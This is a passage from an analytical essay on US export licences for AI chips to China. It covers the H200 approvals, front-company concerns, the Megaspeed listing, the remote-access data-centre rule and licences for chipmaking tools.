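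An exporter that wants to supply a company on the Entity List cannot make the certification about listed parties, so its application goes back to a presumption of denial. If BIS lists the buyer after granting the licence, the certification is no longer true, and the exporter would have to tell BIS because the EAR treat statements in an application as continuing in effect. BIS would then have an obvious reason to revoke the licence, but the January rule does not end it automatically.

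The promise about remote access may be more useful, because it can affect chips that have already arrived. Suppose a Chinese cloud company rents its H200s to a start-up and BIS later lists the start-up. On the most natural reading, the cloud company would have to cut off the start-up, whether or not any chips remained to ship. BIS would have trouble checking this from Washington and would depend on reports from the cloud company, which would lose a customer by complying.

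BIS can also stop shipments without changing the licences. It may withdraw a testing laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason", and exporters cannot ship until a qualified laboratory has certified the chips. Testing also gives the government a chance to hold each batch while it is in the United States.

In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Under Secretary Kessler argued that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers will keep building on American products. Frequent revocations would undermine this aim, because buyers who expect to lose their supply have good reason to choose Chinese chips. The argument also depends on willing buyers, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said before the rule came out that China was "rejecting" the H200, as Roy noted in *Nvidia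 H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

### The licences released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of the applications that followed. Nvidia and AMD had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved about 26 per cent of them. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the totals for four well-known buyers.

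| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total | Joined the Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | under 1% | June 2026 |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69% | – |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% | – |

Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, thought the approvals were "not that many" and saw no sign that BIS was agreeing to everything. Approving one chip in four may be less cautious than it looks, because exporters often ask for far more than they expect to sell, as the firearms licences showed. If these requests were also inflated, a quarter of the chips requested could be all that Chinese buyers wanted.

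There are better reasons to doubt that BIS looked closely at the buyers. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low", so the ratings couldn't help officials decide which customers to investigate. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". BIS replied that several agencies take part in its decisions and that Congress had also received information about denials. This answers the claim that BIS approved everything, but it doesn't explain how officials assessed the buyers they accepted.

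Two lesser-known companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, caused the most alarm. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the committee, said that Nvidia's applications named both, and he called them "fake companies" and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither replied to CNBC's requests for comment. Mast said "if BIS approved" when discussing sales to them, so the applications do not establish that they received a licence.

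If BIS did license sales through front companies, it might not need to revoke the licences. A licence is void from the start if someone concealed a material fact in the application, and hiding that the buyer was a front for another company would surely count. Officials would have to prove the concealment, but in the meantime they could suspend the licence under section 750.8 without proof.

### The buyers were on a different list

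The committee described Alibaba and Tencent as "Chinese Military Companies", which is the Pentagon's designation and does not put them on the Entity List.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD do not appear to have been on the Entity List when BIS approved the chips. The January rule allows case-by-case review only if no party to the sale is listed. Mast's committee also wanted to show how lenient BIS had been, so it is unlikely to have relied on the Pentagon's list if it could have cited the Entity List. The same reasoning applies less firmly to the Tencent subsidiaries named on the licences, because a subsidiary can have its own entry, and ruling that out takes a name-by-name search.

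The records therefore show licences for companies that BIS might list in future. If BIS added Tencent to the Entity List, Nvidia would probably hold a valid licence issued before the listing. Whether Nvidia could keep shipping under that licence is unsettled, and the answer would affect up to 150,000 AI chips.

Four companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies account for 31 per cent of the approvals in the records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026. Only Tencent, with 17 per cent, was already on the list during that period. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June, and Bloomberg Law reported that some buyers were listed only after BIS had cleared their licences. McGuire, the former National Security Council official who had criticised the Hua Hong letters, found it "astonishing" that designated Chinese military companies had received over 30 per cent of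 the chips, but the records show approvals, not deliveries.

The timing weakens McGuire's criticism of the original decisions but strengthens the case for reviewing them. If the Defense Department had no objection to 75,000 chips for Alibaba in the spring and named Alibaba a military company in June, either it learned something in between or it applied different standards, and officials ought to find out which. The department's test is broad enough to include an affiliation with China's industry ministry, so a designation justifies reviewing a licence but not necessarily revoking it.

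The Affiliates Rule could matter more for companies like Maginfra and New Matrix than for Tencent. If the rule returns in January 2027 and listed companies own at least half of either firm, that firm will come under Entity List restrictions without being listed itself. BIS would need to know who owns the firm, which is hard to establish for a company with an empty office.

### How many chips have shipped

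The Washington Examiner reported that the shipments were still "approved, not shipped" on 11 May 2026. Nvidia has since delivered some chips. It announced in November that H200 and related chips had brought in $2.4 billion in China in one quarter.

At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 69,000 to 96,000 chips, or 8 to 11 per cent of the approved total. The true number could be lower, because "related" chips may include other products. It could also be higher, because the $2.4 billion leaves out AMD's sales and anything Nvidia shipped between 11 May and the start of that quarter. Even if Nvidia had shipped as many chips in the previous quarter, nearly four-fifths of the approved total would not have been shipped.

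Nvidia described its H200 shipments as limited and fully authorised. Its spokesperson, John Rizzo, told CNBC that the review had taken more than half a year, that BIS had imposed "strict conditions", and that the company had "since stopped shipping H200s to China". He did not attribute the halt to BIS. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, said sales in China were limited because Beijing had not authorised imports. If he is right, Beijing has kept more American AI chips out of China since May than BIS has.

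BIS does not appear to have announced that it revoked or suspended any of these licences. It could have done so privately, since it acts by letter under section 750.8, and Rizzo's statement would be consistent with that. But it is more likely that the licences remain in force. With the usual four-year term, they would expire between December 2029 and May 2030, although BIS may have set shorter terms for such sensitive goods.

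The current halt depends on Nvidia and Beijing, so it can end quickly. If China allowed imports again, Nvidia could presumably resume shipments under its existing licences without a new application for American officials to consider. This makes the pause an unusually good time for a review. Most of the chips are probably still unshipped, and suspending the licences now would cost Nvidia little in immediate sales. But it would strain relations between Washington and Beijing, which have just extended their trade truce, and give Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips.

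Tencent's 150,000 H200s would give one Chinese company a very large amount of computing power, even though the order would be small for the world's chip industry. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, which is a fair point about Nvidia's finances but a poor measure of the chips' value to China.

### Megaspeed: chips without a licence to revoke

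BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, in November 2026, but there may be no export licences to review for its chip deals with Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that these deals were worth $12 billion, five times Nvidia's sales in China in one quarter ($2.4 billion). Some of the chips may have gone to China. The published reports do not mention export licences for the deals.

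Until 19 November 2026, an American company did not generally need a licence to send advanced chips to a Singaporean buyer unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. The rule for buyers with Chinese headquarters or parents dates from 17 November 2023 and applies wherever the buyer is located, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May. Whether Nvidia needed licences therefore depends largely on who owned and ran Megaspeed. Johnson calls it a Chinese company, while most reports call it Singapore-based. If "Chinese" means that its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, the two descriptions would lead to opposite legal results.

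Bot Mutiny reports that BIS listed "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's Singaporean and Thai companies. 7Road is also the name of a Chinese games developer, which hints at a connection, but an alias does not establish who Megaspeed's ultimate parent was. Megaspeed says it has complied with all applicable laws.

BIS had also made its own rule harder to follow. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers into a new worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had gone too. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) says the new guidance resolved that ambiguity. The confusion probably wouldn't do much to excuse Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed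 on its internal no-sell list in June 2025, so it presumably made most of those sales while the original requirement was clearly in force or just after the Diffusion Rule replaced it.

The dates in Pereira, in *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns*, show how slowly the government acted:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US government begins investigating Megaspeed |
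| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list |
| November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed about 17 months before BIS did. BIS's listing still matters because a company's private list does not bind distributors, server makers or other chip suppliers.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, saying that Commerce "had the pen". Trump later backed Lutnick. Bessent's complaint is only partly right, because although Commerce chairs the End-User Review Committee, State, Defense or Energy could also have proposed the listing and had it approved by majority vote. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, proposed a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days.

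Congress is now trying to establish what Nvidia knew. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted after 11 hours of questioning that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huang says in his defence that the company did not know. A Republican senator has demanded the letters that Commerce sent to Nvidia. Their type will matter as much as their date, because only an "is informed" letter naming Megaspeed would have created a licence requirement. Even a request for sales records, though, would have been a strong hint.

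### What listing Megaspeed can still change

Megaspeed keeps the chips it already has. Its suppliers now need a licence even for replacement parts, repaired servers and controlled software. This will make a large data centre harder to maintain but will not shut it down. The licence requirement has even less effect on chips already smuggled into China.

BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand by name, including Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. It had to name them because the Affiliates Rule is suspended. While the suspension lasts, the listing does not cover any subsidiary that BIS missed or that Megaspeed sets up later, though exporters would be unwise to ignore a link to Megaspeed.

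McGuire noticed another possible gap, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and the new entries lack the footnote that BIS uses to extend a listing to more foreign-made goods. But BIS spokesperson Thomas Wackman said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. A Commerce official added that existing rules give BIS jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad.

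BIS has the better argument on advanced chips. Its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing makes such chips subject to the EAR worldwide, and the listing covers everything subject to the EAR. McGuire's point is stronger for other equipment, because a foreign company that makes ordinary networking gear or cooling systems with American technology might still be able to supply Megaspeed without a licence.

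### Data centres outside China

A Chinese company can use AI chips without owning them by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. BIS tried to restrict this with the rule it released on 16 November 2026, a week before it listed Megaspeed. Unusually, BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

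The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is equivalent to only about 760 H200s. Sites that the operator has linked to work as a unit count as one, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting its chips among them. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat.

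The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. Many future sales to South-East Asia will therefore need an individual licence for the first time. If BIS later adds one of these buyers to the Entity List, there will be licences to reconsider, whereas there may have been none for Megaspeed.

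A change in how installed AI chips are used can require a licence even after the original export, according to Morrison Foerster. This is unusual, because under most export rules the government's control weakens once the goods reach a lawful buyer. For example, a Malaysian data centre that bought 2,000 H200s to serve local banks would need a licence to rent most of them to a Chinese AI company, even if it had bought the chips second-hand.

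Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that needs more American chips to expand. It matters little to an operator that already has enough, and hardly at all to Megaspeed, which already faces a presumption of denial for everything it might buy.

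The 90-day period gives operators of existing services time to comply but does not clearly excuse their earlier conduct. BIS made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that applies for a licence will presumably have to describe those services to BIS, which may think they were unlawful, so some operators may prefer to drop their Chinese customers quietly.

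The rule has a conditional 30-day savings clause for goods already on their way. BIS's summary of the rule does not address individual licences that exporters already hold, so their status is as uncertain as it is when a company is added to the Entity List. An exporter with a valid licence for a particular data centre can argue that it already has the licence the new control requires. BIS could answer that officials approved the sale without considering remote access by Chinese companies. That answer is weaker for the H200 licences, because the January rule already required exporters to disclose remote users in China.

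Investors were asking about these sales before the rule came out. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote in November that Nvidia "did nothing to assuage growing concerns" about Asian data centres that serve Chinese AI laboratories. These sales may matter more than the H200 licences. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot sell to China at all, and rent them to a customer in Shenzhen.

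### Tools and parts for Chinese AI chips

Licences for goods other than AI chips can also increase China's supply of those chips. Huawei designs its own AI processors, and SMIC makes them with equipment that includes American tools. Both companies are on the Entity List. A licence to send SMIC an etching machine or chemicals may therefore also help Huawei, even though the licence does not name it.

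Restrictions on foreign foundries have made this route more important. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List under footnote 4. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that foundries now need a BIS licence to send chips to these companies. A designer that cannot get its chips made in Taiwan has to rely on a factory in China, and the factory needs chipmaking tools. BIS also tightened controls on those tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which it published with more Entity List additions.

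A hypothetical production line that processed 2,000 wafers a month, with 30 working AI chips on each, would make 720,000 chips a year. That is not far short of the 879,868 that BIS approved for export, and the line could make that many again each year. Chinese chips are less powerful than the H200, and a production line needs hundreds of machines from several countries, so no single American licence would account for the whole output. Still, a few licences for critical tools could matter more than one large licence for finished chips.

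BIS granted very few new licences for listed companies in 2025 after the Biden administration left office, but older licences are a particular concern because a four-year licence granted in late 2024 would run until late 2028. BIS has not published how many of these older licences remain in force or how many cover chip-making tools.

A late review can achieve more with licences to supply chip factories than with the H200 licences. A chip factory keeps needing materials, spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, which is why the 2023 suspension threatened production at SMIC's most advanced plant. So BIS can still gain something by revoking a licence for parts or servicing years after the main equipment arrived, unless the factory has found another supplier or built up a large stock. If officials have time to review only some old licences, they should start with those for AI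 chips that have not shipped and for the parts and materials that keep advanced factories running.
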